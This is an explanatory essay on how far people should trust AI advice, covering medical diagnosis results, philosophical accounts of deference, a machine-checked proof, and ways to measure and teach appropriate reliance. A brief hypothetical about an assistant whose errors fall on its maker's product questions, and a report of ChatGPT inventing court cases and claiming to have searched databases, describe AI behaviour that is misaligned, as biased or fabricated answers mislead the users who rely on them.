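Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO is a real example of a wide gap. *Science* published the study on 22 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), and Microsoft AI presented the system in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the test. A diagnostician receives a short case summary that does not reveal the answer, then asks questions and orders medical tests, one turn at a time, before committing to a diagnosis.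 A "gatekeeper" program answers from the full case report, and a "judge" program scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as correct.

On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the diagnostic tool MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. Physicians who could use textbooks and web searches were right 36% of the time, and those who could not were right 22% of the time. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, gives these figures and also reports that on cases from American emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

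The override formula still works for open-ended diagnoses, because replacing one wrong diagnosis with another leaves the score unchanged. If their errors are independent, only MAI-DxO would be right in 53% of the hard cases, and only the physician with references in 6%. That physician should overrule MAI-DxO only if she is at least 8.7 times as likely to do so when she alone is right as when it alone is right. For the emergency cases, the required ratio is about 4.5. Few people can judge their own hunches that well, so a physician who overruled MAI-DxO as readily as she would a junior colleague would probably diagnose fewer of these patients correctly than one who deferred to it.

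It is less clear how far this result applies outside the test. The physicians were generalists, and as 박 notes, citing TechCrunch, hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams. The journal's cases are also medical puzzles, unlike most of what a clinic sees in a normal week. When the case report did not contain a test result, the gatekeeper made up a realistic one. These caveats don't make the 36% any better, but they do limit what a doctor can infer about the patient in front of her. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should provide more evidence on this.

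The result is also specific to MAI-DxO, which has several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses and debate them before it answers. A patient who reads the headline and then trusts the free chatbot on his phone is relying on a different system's result.

### Who establishes the 90%?

The derivation assumed that an AI system answers correctly 90% of the time and treated that figure as known. The figure has to be accurate for the kind of question at hand, and it has to stay accurate. If the system is actually right 60% of the time, the same person, who is right 70% of the time, should override it whenever they disagree, so a mistake about reliability can reverse the right policy.

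An AI system's errors may also fall where they serve someone's interests. Imagine an assistant that answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly. Its maker sells kitchen appliances, 20 of the questions ask which appliance to buy, and all ten errors are among those 20. The advertised 99% accuracy is correct, but the assistant gets only half of the appliance questions right. A customer who deferred to it on appliances because of its overall score would be relying on a correct figure that doesn't reflect its accuracy on those questions.

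Somebody has to find out how reliable the system is, but it need not be the person who defers. One accountant, Ruth, checked the tax system's answers every week, and the other, Daniel, never did. Suppose a third, Leila, checks nothing herself but reads a monthly audit in which a colleague compares the system's answers with the tax code, topic by topic. She relies on the system as heavily as Daniel does and is no more able than he is to explain why an answer is right. But when the audit shows 60% accuracy on pensions, she stops accepting pension answers. Her trust is not deferential, even though she defers to the system, because it depends on how reliable the system has been found to be.

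Leila still has to judge the auditor. Alvin Goldman's 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* asks how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can listen to them argue and see who answers the other's points, although a smooth talker may win the argument. She can ask how many other experts agree with each of them, what qualified judges think of them, and whether either has something to gain. She can also look at their track records, which Goldman thought especially promising. For example, a novice who cannot calculate when an eclipse will happen can still check whether it happens at the predicted time.

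Goldman warned that the number of people who agree with a claim is, by itself, little evidence that it is true. If a guru has a thousand followers who repeat whatever he says, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own word. The same applies when one chatbot gives the same answer five times, and to some extent when five chatbots that learned from much the same text agree.

### Do the usual cues work on chatbots?

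Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis in philosophy, argues that the criteria for trusting human experts mostly apply to AI systems too. Chatbots probably have no beliefs or intentions, so on the standard definitions they can't testify or be authorities. Bell reports that Rico Hauswald responds by redefining an epistemic authority as anything whose indications of the truth are strong enough that one should adopt the belief they suggest. Bell objects that this would make a tree's rings an authority on its age. He would keep the old definitions and reason about an AI *as if* it were a human witness, except where a difference between them matters to the question. He thinks consensus, track record and bias bear on whether an AI is likely to be correct in the same way as they do for a human expert.

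Tree rings are less of a problem than Bell suggests for someone deciding what to believe. People sensibly defer to them because ring counts have matched known ages. Bell's optimism about the differences between AI systems and human witnesses is harder to accept, because the differences he lists include the possibility of hacking and the biases of whoever built the system. Either can change how likely an answer is to be correct without being visible in the answer.

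*On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) is much more pessimistic. Magnus describes five ways people judge claims they find online and argues that chatbots undermine all of them. The first is authority, which he thinks a chatbot cannot have because it has a model of how people talk but no model of the world they talk about. In his view, its sentences are therefore "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true.

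Magnus's weakest argument is that AI systems have no concern for truth. A thermometer has none either, and people rightly believe it. MAI-DxO names the right disease far more often than the physicians did, whatever goes on inside it. His examples also date from 2023, when ChatGPT invented court cases for a lawyer and wrote that it had found them in legal databases, which it had no means of searching. Chatbots that can search have since become common.

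His other points hold up better today. People who talk like physicists usually know some physics, because it is hard to learn to talk that way without picking some up. A language model can imitate the style without the knowledge, so an expert tone is no longer evidence of expertise. Checking whether an answer is plausible can expose an error but can't confirm that the answer is right. When ChatGPT told Magnus that the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" was named after James, Popper and Lewis, he could reject the claim without knowing anything about the thesis. An answer that named the right three people could still have been wrong about everything else, with no hint that it was a guess.

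A careful user would probably spot-check a source by asking about things she already knows, then trust it on the rest if it does well. (Magnus calls this "calibration", in a different sense from Lee and See's.) This works reasonably well with a human expert, whose knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where hers does. But ChatGPT gave Magnus a good account of inductive risk, a well-known topic in the philosophy of science, and then gave nonsensical answers about an obscure, closely related thesis. The earlier good answers helped produce the bad ones. When he asked about the thesis without the earlier questions, the chatbot replied that it had no information.

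Spot-checks become less informative as AI systems improve. A system that is right 99% of the time will pass 20 checks without an error about 82% of the time, and one that is right 95% of the time will do so about 36% of the time. A user who finds no mistakes in 20 answers can't tell which system she has, although one makes five times as many errors as the other. She would need about 300 consecutive error-free checks to be reasonably sure that the error rate is below 1%, and the result would apply only to the kind of question she checked. Few private users will do this, but a hospital or a consumer association could.

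Even that record would go out of date, because companies adjust chatbots between major updates. Magnus calls them "moving targets" for this reason. When a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, it may have improved, or its makers may have patched that one answer. He suggests consulting several sources and believing what they agree on, but then asks why anyone with good traditional sources would need the chatbot. One reply in 2026 is that an AI system is the best source available for some hard questions, as MAI-DxO was for those 304 cases.

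Magnus ends with a rule adapted from the sociologist Harry Collins that people should not trust chatbots without a reason they can explain clearly. He presents the rule as a caution, but it allows a lot of deference. For example, a nurse who doesn't know how a system works can still give a clear reason to trust it: "Our hospital tried this version on last year's cases, and it did better than we did."

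### A proof that nobody had to take on trust

Sometimes a separate check makes the source's reliability irrelevant. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. No one could read all 17 million lines of the proof, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in its being right, but it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step.

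A day later mathematicians and programmers who work with Lean certified it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days before the certification:

- Is the statement right? A long computer-checked proof is worthless if it proves something subtly different from the famous conjecture. The definition of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Alpöge therefore couldn't have worded it to suit his proof, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out.
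- Does the code compile? Dozens of people built the library and got the same file of raw proof steps.
- Does it prove that statement? Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's wording and found an exact match.
- Is the proof valid? Several checking programs, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with their own proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one. The checkers worked on an inert copy, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

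The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland checked Anthropic's proof using Claude Code, the company's own programming agent. He published the logs and named the programs in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). One of these programs, an independent checker called nanoda, went through the full proof in under 28 minutes. Anyone who distrusted the agent because Anthropic made it could run nanoda without it, and other people did repeat the checks.

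A reader who now believes the Riemann hypothesis is still deferring, much as Hardwig's physicists deferred to one another. She trusts the Lean community, the vetted definition and the basic axioms. She doesn't need a view about how often Claude is right, because the certificate would be equally good evidence even if Claude had produced a thousand failed proofs first. Lackey's worry about absurd testimony barely applies here, since the checkers would have rejected a file with an absurd step in it.

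The certificate covers one theorem and its proof. It doesn't support anything Claude might say in English about why the proof works, and KIberblick noted two days after the release that nobody had yet understood the proof. People could defer at once on whether the hypothesis is true, but they still had to work out why it is true.

Few answers from an AI system can be checked both easily and completely. A lawyer can look up each case a chatbot cites, which exposes invented cases but not misreadings of real ones. Programmers can run tests on AI-written code, and the tests catch the faults that somebody thought to test for. For a suspected cancer, the nearest equivalent is a biopsy. Because a biopsy is slow and unpleasant, someone must first decide whether the patient needs one, and that is often the question the patient was asking the AI.

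## Measuring whether trust matches reliability

The best way to find out whether a lesson has taught learners to decide which AI answers to check is to watch them decide. The tester needs to know the correct answers to the questions and how the AI system has performed on them. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) screened more than 1,000 papers and kept 96 that had tried to match people's trust to a system's ability. They left out studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because nobody can tell whether a change in trust is appropriate without knowing the system's ability. Even among the 96, poor measurement often made it hard to tell what an intervention had achieved.

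### Answer, advice, answer

In the basic test, a learner answers a question alone, sees the AI system's answer, and then gives a final answer. Some of the system's answers are wrong, and the learner is not told which. Of the 22 papers that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews, 20 used a version of this test.

The simplest scores are the over-reliance rate, which is the share of wrong advice a user accepts, and the under-reliance rate, which is the share of right advice a user rejects. Suppose Amira answers 40 true-or-false questions with advice from a chatbot that is right on 30 of them. Her final answers agree with the chatbot's on 27 of those 30 and on 4 of the 10 it gets wrong. Her under-reliance rate is 10% and her over-reliance rate is 40%.

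The 40% overstates how gullible she was. On three of those four questions, she had already chosen the same wrong answer before she saw the chatbot's. She gave up a right answer for the chatbot's wrong one only once.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore count only the questions on which the learner and the AI start out disagreeing and one of them is right. They calculate two shares:

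- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the questions the learner first got wrong and the AI got right, the share on which she switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the questions she first got right and the AI got wrong, the share on which she kept her own answer.

Amira initially got 8 of the 30 questions wrong and switched her answer on 5 of them, so her RAIR is 5/8, or 63%. She initially got 7 of the other 10 right and kept 6 of those answers, so her RSR is 6/7, or 86%. These measures are more precise, but they use only 15 of her 40 questions.

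Both numbers are necessary. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples gave people a higher RAIR than explanations that only listed the features behind the AI's answer. But the examples also lowered RSR, meaning that people gave up more of their own right answers. If only RAIR had been reported, the examples would have looked like a success.

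RAIR and RSR can still mislead when read separately. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Among people who saw only the AI's verdict, RSR was 72%, and the researchers took this as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. But their RAIR was 30%, so they also kept their own answer 70% of the time when the AI was right. They usually kept their own answer either way, switching for 30% of the right advice and 28% of the wrong advice, which is almost no sign that they could tell the two apart. With the AI's key words highlighted, people did a little better, switching for 39% of the right advice and 31% of the wrong advice.

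### Discernment and readiness to accept

Signal detection theory separates a learner's discernment from her stubbornness or gullibility. It assumes that each piece of advice seems more or less believable to her, and that she accepts whatever passes her threshold. Right advice seems more believable than wrong advice on average, but their ranges of believability overlap. Her discernment is the distance between the two averages, and her stubbornness or gullibility depends on how high she sets the threshold.

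Let *H* be the share of right advice she accepts (the hit rate) and *F* the share of wrong advice she accepts (the false-alarm rate, which is the same as the over-reliance rate). The standard formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are:

d-prime = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

criterion = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(20%) is −0.84. A d-prime of zero means she accepts right and wrong advice equally often. A negative criterion means she leans towards accepting advice, and a positive one means she leans towards rejecting it.

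Now suppose a school tries out two lessons on similar classes:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d-prime | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before teaching | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| After lesson X | 75% | 27% | 1.29 | −0.03 |
| After lesson Y | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |

Lesson X made learners more suspicious of all advice but hardly changed their ability to tell right advice from wrong, as measured by d-prime. Over-reliance fell by almost half, which a school could truthfully advertise, but learners now reject a quarter of the right answers instead of a tenth. After lesson Y, they accept as much right advice as before and much less wrong advice, so they have become better at telling the two apart.

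*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction by dividing lost performance into two parts. One part comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and the other from failing to tell cases apart. A warning may be enough to fix the first, but people can reduce the second only by getting better at telling cases apart.

Real users often have both problems. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements on subjects including skin cancer, deepfakes and the likelihood of rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, people adopted it in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong. These rates give a d-prime of about 0.4.

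The AI disagreed with people and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. Per 100 cases, people corrected about seven of their own mistakes and gave up between two and three right answers, for a net gain of about 4.5 right answers. They would have gained eight if they had adopted the AI's answer at every disagreement. Berger and colleagues conclude that people were not good enough at telling right advice from wrong and also relied on the advice too little. They propose having a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, break the tie, so that no one has to judge the advice. This beat giving people advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

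On a short test, a learner can easily accept all the right advice, which gives her an *H* of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, uses the common fix of adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. With this fix, a learner who accepts all ten right pieces of advice and rejects all ten wrong ones gets a d-prime of 3.38. With five of each, a perfect learner gets only 2.77, so scores from tests of different lengths aren't comparable.

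The other difficulty is that one learner's d-prime is noisy. With 20 right and 20 wrong pieces of advice, its standard error is nearly 0.5 at the "before teaching" rates, which is too large for grading a pupil. The average over a class of 30 similar learners has a standard error of about 0.1.

### The base-rate trap

Experimenters often include a lot of wrong advice because each wrong answer gives them another chance to observe over-reliance, but so much wrong advice can make a bad lesson look effective.

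Suppose a learner who rejects a piece of advice works the question out for herself and gets it right 70% of the time, whether or not the advice was right. If *e* is the share of advice that is wrong, then

accuracy = (1 − *e*) × [*H* + 0.7 × (1 − *H*)] + *e* × 0.7 × (1 − *F*)

After lesson X, the learner is right on 92.5% of the questions with right advice and 51.1% of those with wrong advice. If half the advice is wrong, her overall accuracy is the average of the two, 71.8%. The same sum for the other learners gives:

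| | Accuracy when half the advice is wrong | Accuracy when 2% is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before teaching | 66.0% | 95.8% |
| After lesson X | 71.8% | 91.7% |
| After lesson Y | 76.5% | 96.2% |

In a test where half the advice is wrong, lesson X raises learners' accuracy by nearly six percentage points. If they then use a chatbot that is wrong 2% of the time, the same lesson lowers their accuracy by about four points, roughly doubling their errors from 4.2 to 8.3 per hundred questions. Lesson X helps only if more than about 22% of the advice is wrong.

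The problem is worse with true-or-false questions, because a learner who rejects correct advice will always answer incorrectly. At a 2% error rate, lesson X would lower accuracy from 89% to 75%.

Lesson Y helps at both error rates, but it adds less than half a point when the chatbot is very reliable. How much discernment is worth teaching for a given system depends on how serious the remaining errors are, and a 2% error rate is more serious for drug doses than for spelling.

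When most of the advice is right, anything that makes people more compliant will look like an improvement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations raised the share of trials on which people relied appropriately by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 points with another. But the explanations changed people's readiness to follow the AI by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, and the paper warns against reading the gain as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong.

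These calculations keep the learner's acceptance rates fixed while the error rate changes. But learners may drift towards accepting everything when errors are rare, which is another reason to test them at the error rate they will meet in practice.

### Why questionnaires are weak evidence

Asking people how much they trust AI, or how much they know about it, is much easier than putting them through 40 questions, and their answers do carry some information. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. But this correlation doesn't show whether the advice they followed was right.

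Trust ratings also don't reliably reflect changes in behaviour. In the hotel review experiment, people who saw highlighted words adopted more of the right advice than people who didn't, but the two groups rated their trust in the AI almost the same, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale.

Trust can also reflect how often a system agrees with its user. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) had people predict whether speed daters would want to meet again. A model agreed with the majority view on 40%, 70% or 100% of the first 20 questions, which were ones people tend to feel sure about. Participants were not told whether they or the model were right, yet the level of agreement affected how much they relied on the model for the last ten questions. Lu and Yin warn that people who lack this feedback may over-rely on a model that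 shares their biases. In another experiment, participants learned the model's overall accuracy after the first 20 questions, and their reliance then depended mostly on that accuracy.

Self-rated AI literacy has done no better. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and had them consult ChatGPT on each one. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, and people without help in an earlier study averaged 9.5. Participants' confidence in individual answers was only slightly higher when they were right (82 out of 100) than when they were wrong (77). The same pattern appeared in a second study, in which 452 people could earn money by judging their own performance accurately.

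In a journal study published in October 2025, people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but the data don't support so strong a claim. The correlation was 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation, and the parts of the questionnaire about practical use and critical appraisal showed no reliable link with overestimation. People also rated their literacy after the test, so those who thought they had done very well may have rated themselves higher as a result. It is safer to conclude that a high self-rating is not evidence of good judgement.

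In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), trust ratings were a misleading guide to whom an AI assistant would persuade. In the experiment, 407 people in Britain said whether an imaginary city should approve a flood barrier budget that experts had recommended. They then talked to the assistant, which argued against the experts. Of those who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% changed their minds, depending on the assistant's style. People who said they were more familiar with AI terms rated the assistant as less competent but were more likely to end up agreeing with it.

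The budget question had no right answer, so the result shows that participants relied on AI but can't show whether they relied on it too much. The effects were also modest. Yazan and colleagues suggest that self-rated literacy may partly measure confidence, and they cite earlier work in which people who scored low on an objective literacy test were more receptive to AI.

A better questionnaire would replace items such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" with questions that have a right answer. Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants how many of the 20 problems ChatGPT would have solved on its own. The average guess after the test was 17.7 and the true figure was 13.7, so participants overtrusted ChatGPT by four problems on average. A teacher could ask for one such estimate per type of question. If her pupils put a chatbot at 18 out of 20 on general history and 17 out of 20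 on the history of their town, and its real scores are 18 and 8, she knows that their trust is too high for town history and has poor resolution. She would still need the three-step test to find out what they will do with the chatbot's next answer.

### Classifying real conversations

The three-step test makes everyone commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Students who open a chatbot because they are stuck may have no first answer, so RAIR and RSR don't apply to them. Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, worked out a classification that does without it. In autumn 2023 they let students in science, mathematics, economics and public health courses use ChatGPT on short quizzes, and they collected 315 conversations from 182 students. For each conversation they asked four yes-or-no questions. Was ChatGPT correct? Did it address what the student had asked? Did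 the student follow it? Was the student's final answer right? A wrong reply automatically counts as not addressing the question, which leaves 12 possible types:

| ChatGPT's reply | Followed, final answer right | Followed, final answer wrong | Not followed, right | Not followed, wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 65 | 66 | 35 | 46 | 212 |
| Correct but beside the point | 1 | 1 | 6 | 39 | 47 |
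| Wrong | 17 | 13 | 9 | 17 | 56 |

Zheng and colleagues note that 46 students ignored good help and failed, while only 13 followed a wrong answer and failed, and they take this as a sign that students weren't over-relying on ChatGPT. But ChatGPT gave correct and relevant help almost four times as often as it gave wrong answers, so students had far more chances to ignore good help than to follow a wrong answer. The rates of the two mistakes are nearly equal, at 22% of correct and relevant replies (46 of 212) and 23% of wrong ones (13 of 56). Students followed 62% of the correct and relevant replies and 54% of the wrong ones, and with so few wrong replies, the gap could easily be chance. The students were cautious, but these counts are little evidence that they could tell good replies from wrong ones.

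The table also shows failures unrelated to trust. Half of the students who followed correct, relevant help still got the question wrong. In one example, ChatGPT gave the right formula for a change in entropy, heat divided by temperature. One student divided by 293 and got the right answer, while another divided by 20, apparently because he had left the temperature in Celsius. Other students made no progress because they asked about "this" problem without telling ChatGPT what the problem was. These students need lessons in physics and in asking questions, which a course would miss if it only measured how often they followed ChatGPT.

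GPT-4o, an AI model, did most of the labelling and agreed with human labels in just over 85% of the cases the researchers checked. That is good enough for the big categories but unreliable for one that contains 13 conversations. The students were also new to ChatGPT and used to human tutors, so the proportions are weak evidence about students in 2026. A school can still apply the method to its own chat logs if it has permission and knows the right answers.

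### A minimum test

Suppose a school has 120 pupils and a homework chatbot that gets 10% of its answers wrong. Even without a research budget, the school can find out whether a lesson works, provided it plans the test before teaching it.

A random half of the pupils should take the lesson while the others have an ordinary lesson of the same length. Afterwards, everybody does the three-step test with 40 questions, of which the chatbot gets four wrong, the same error rate as at home. Four wrong answers are too few to assess any single pupil well, but 60 pupils make 240 decisions about wrong advice. The main score on this set is the number of correct final answers. Everybody then does another 40 questions, of which the chatbot gets 20 wrong, to give a steadier estimate of d-prime and the criterion. The realistic set has to come first, because pupils who had already seen 20 mistakes would be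 suspicious of the chatbot when they took it.

The pupils should repeat both sets with new questions a couple of months later. A lesson full of alarming examples may make them wary only for an afternoon, and a teacher who tested them at the end of the lesson would mistake that wariness for learning. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, most studies measure reliance interaction by interaction and neglect how it develops over time.

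Finally, the school should change the system, for example by swapping in a version that is better on town history but worse on dates. It could then show the pupils the correct answers to a few questions, so that they can notice the change, and watch which answers they accept next. If they still accept and reject the same topics, they have only learned where the old chatbot was reliable and will need another lesson after every update.

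*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes a game designed on this principle but reports no results. Players sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt with Otto, a robot that can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces, depending on the round. They decide how much of the work to give Otto, and after every 20 pieces they rate how much they trust it. A player who gives Otto half the work in every round may look sensible on average but has no resolution, because the share doesn't change with Otto's reliability.

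The school has an advantage over most of the research because it can test its own pupils on the system they will use. Of the 22 papers in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 tested novices and seven used a simulated AI, and Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among 96 papers. A term after the test, the school could sort a sample of the pupils' real homework conversations by the four questions above to see whether anything they did in the test carried over.

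## Teaching by explanation and warning

The easiest way to teach people how far to trust an AI system is to explain how it works and where it fails, and tell them to check its answers. A school can fit this on a few pages for every pupil, and companies already show warnings such as "AI can make mistakes" under their chatbots' replies.

Explaining why an AI system makes mistakes would plausibly help pupils judge when to trust it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in 2015 that people often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make even one mistake. Haritz and colleagues think this happens because people don't understand why it went wrong. Pupils who know that a program learned to recognise animals from daylight photographs could guess that it will do badly at night and still use it by day. Haritz and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested this idea in a classroom.

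The argument is weaker for chatbots. A chatbot predicts the next word whether its answer is right or wrong, so learning this gives pupils a reason to be slightly wary of every answer. Some facts about how chatbots work are more useful because they identify a type of question that needs more care. For instance, language models read text in chunks rather than letter by letter, which helps explain why older ones miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Pupils who knew this could be careful with spelling questions, although the lesson went out of date when newer models learned to count the letters.

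### A short text and eight puzzles

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested an explanatory text on 36 Estonian pupils in their final year of school. The pupils solved eight maths puzzles written for children four or five years younger. With each puzzle they saw a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer and decided whether to use it. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong.

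Beforehand, 19 of the pupils read a text that explained how ChatGPT predicts words, how to write prompts, what it gets wrong and how to check its answers, with screenshots of real mistakes. Reading it took a little over four minutes on average. The other 17 read only the introduction, which described what ChatGPT is good at.

Across both groups, pupils adopted wrong advice 52.1% of the time. The last two rows of the table show d-prime and the criterion, calculated from the pooled decisions using the signal detection formulas. D-prime measures discernment, and a criterion closer to zero means less readiness to accept advice.

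| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 48.7% (37 of 76) | 55.9% (38 of 68) |
| Right advice rejected | 36.8% (28 of 76) | 19.1% (13 of 68) |
| d-prime | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Criterion | −0.15 | −0.51 |

The difference in wrong advice accepted could be due to chance, but the difference in right advice rejected probably isn't (p = 0.025). Pupils who read the full text were less ready to accept advice and no better at telling right advice from wrong. They may have been worse at it, but a gap of 0.36 in d-prime could easily be due to chance in a group this small.

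If these rates carried over to a chatbot that gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, pupils who had read the full text would accept about five of the wrong answers instead of about six, and reject 33 of the 90 right answers instead of 17.

With only 36 pupils, the results are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in the acceptance of wrong advice to a 13-point rise. Puppart and Aru doubt that the text turned pupils against ChatGPT in general, because pupils would then have accepted wrong advice less often too, but the sample is too small to rule that out. The study also had no group that read nothing, so the warnings may have made pupils unusually suspicious or may only have cancelled the effect of the praise in the introduction.

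The text's wording helps explain the result. Pupils read that ChatGPT may sometimes fail even at simple maths and logic, and that its errors are unpredictable. All eight puzzles were maths and logic, so a pupil who believed the text had as much reason to doubt ChatGPT's right answers as its wrong ones. The text also recommended asking ChatGPT the same question several times, but pupils couldn't do this because they were working from a screenshot.

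Pupils could still have checked ChatGPT's reasoning. In one puzzle it worked out that an object weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils accepted its final answer anyway. The full text didn't make pupils take longer over their decisions. Pupils who spent longer on the wrong advice accepted less of it, which Puppart and Aru take as support for slow, analytical thinking. But pupils who spent longer on the right advice also accepted less of it.

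### Lower trust, but no clearer idea of when to rely

Warnings can lower trust. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 500 American adults five sample conversations in which a chatbot answered health questions. A baseline group saw only the usual one-line disclaimer. Everyone else first read a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad reply. Some people's cards described health-specific risks, and some people also got cards explaining how language models produce such errors.

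People who read the cards rated their trust in chatbots for health information at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 in the baseline group, a moderate difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones did. Explaining how the errors arise seemed to lower trust a little further, but the evidence for this effect was weak (p = 0.071).

The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot, although Zhou and colleagues had also predicted this effect. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Many people wrote afterwards that they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how.

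Confidence rose only among people who had done better on a test of AI knowledge, which had just two questions. The researchers had not planned their main analysis around this result, and it was one of at least ten such comparisons, although it is strong enough (p = 0.001) to survive a correction for that many. A bigger problem is that participants never had to accept or reject an answer known to be right or wrong, so the better-informed people may have learned when to rely on a chatbot or may only have felt that they had.

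The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a web search for medical questions and for advice on living with a condition, but hardly changed their preferences for companionship or lifestyle advice. This effect is more selective than a general loss of trust, but whether it is an improvement depends on how reliable chatbots are at each task, which the experiment did not measure.

A more elaborate lesson had a similar effect on trust. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people learned how language models work by playing the part of a model being trained. They then rated their AI literacy at 55.2 points on average, compared with 51.4 in a control group of 133 people. Trust in AI fell by 0.43 points among those who took the lesson and by 0.37 in the control group, possibly because both groups had discussed AI's limitations. Learning how a model is trained seems to have added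 very little to the drop.

Studies that test what people already know have found similar results. Tully, Longoni and Appel found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025) that people who scored lower on AI literacy tests were typically more willing to use AI, partly because it seemed magical to them. The baseline group in the health experiment fits this pattern, since the people who knew least about language models trusted them most and were most certain about when to rely on them.

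These findings show that people who know more about AI are less eager to use it. This is sometimes read as evidence that literacy protects people from bad advice, but they could be turning down good advice just as often. The findings also don't show what a lesson would do, because people who already understand AI differ in many other ways from people who don't.

### Longer training

A four-minute text or a set of cards may be too little. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues report a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, which ran from June to August 2025. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

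Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, plus or minus about six.

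The drop on the flawed cases was larger than the average suggests. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound recommendations, it must have averaged about 62% on the three flawed ones, a drop of about 23 points.

The trial shows that physicians were still susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of training, even when they were free not to look at it. It doesn't show that the training was useless, because there was no untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points or many more. There was also no group without access to ChatGPT, so we can't tell from these figures whether the flawed recommendations were worse than no help at all.

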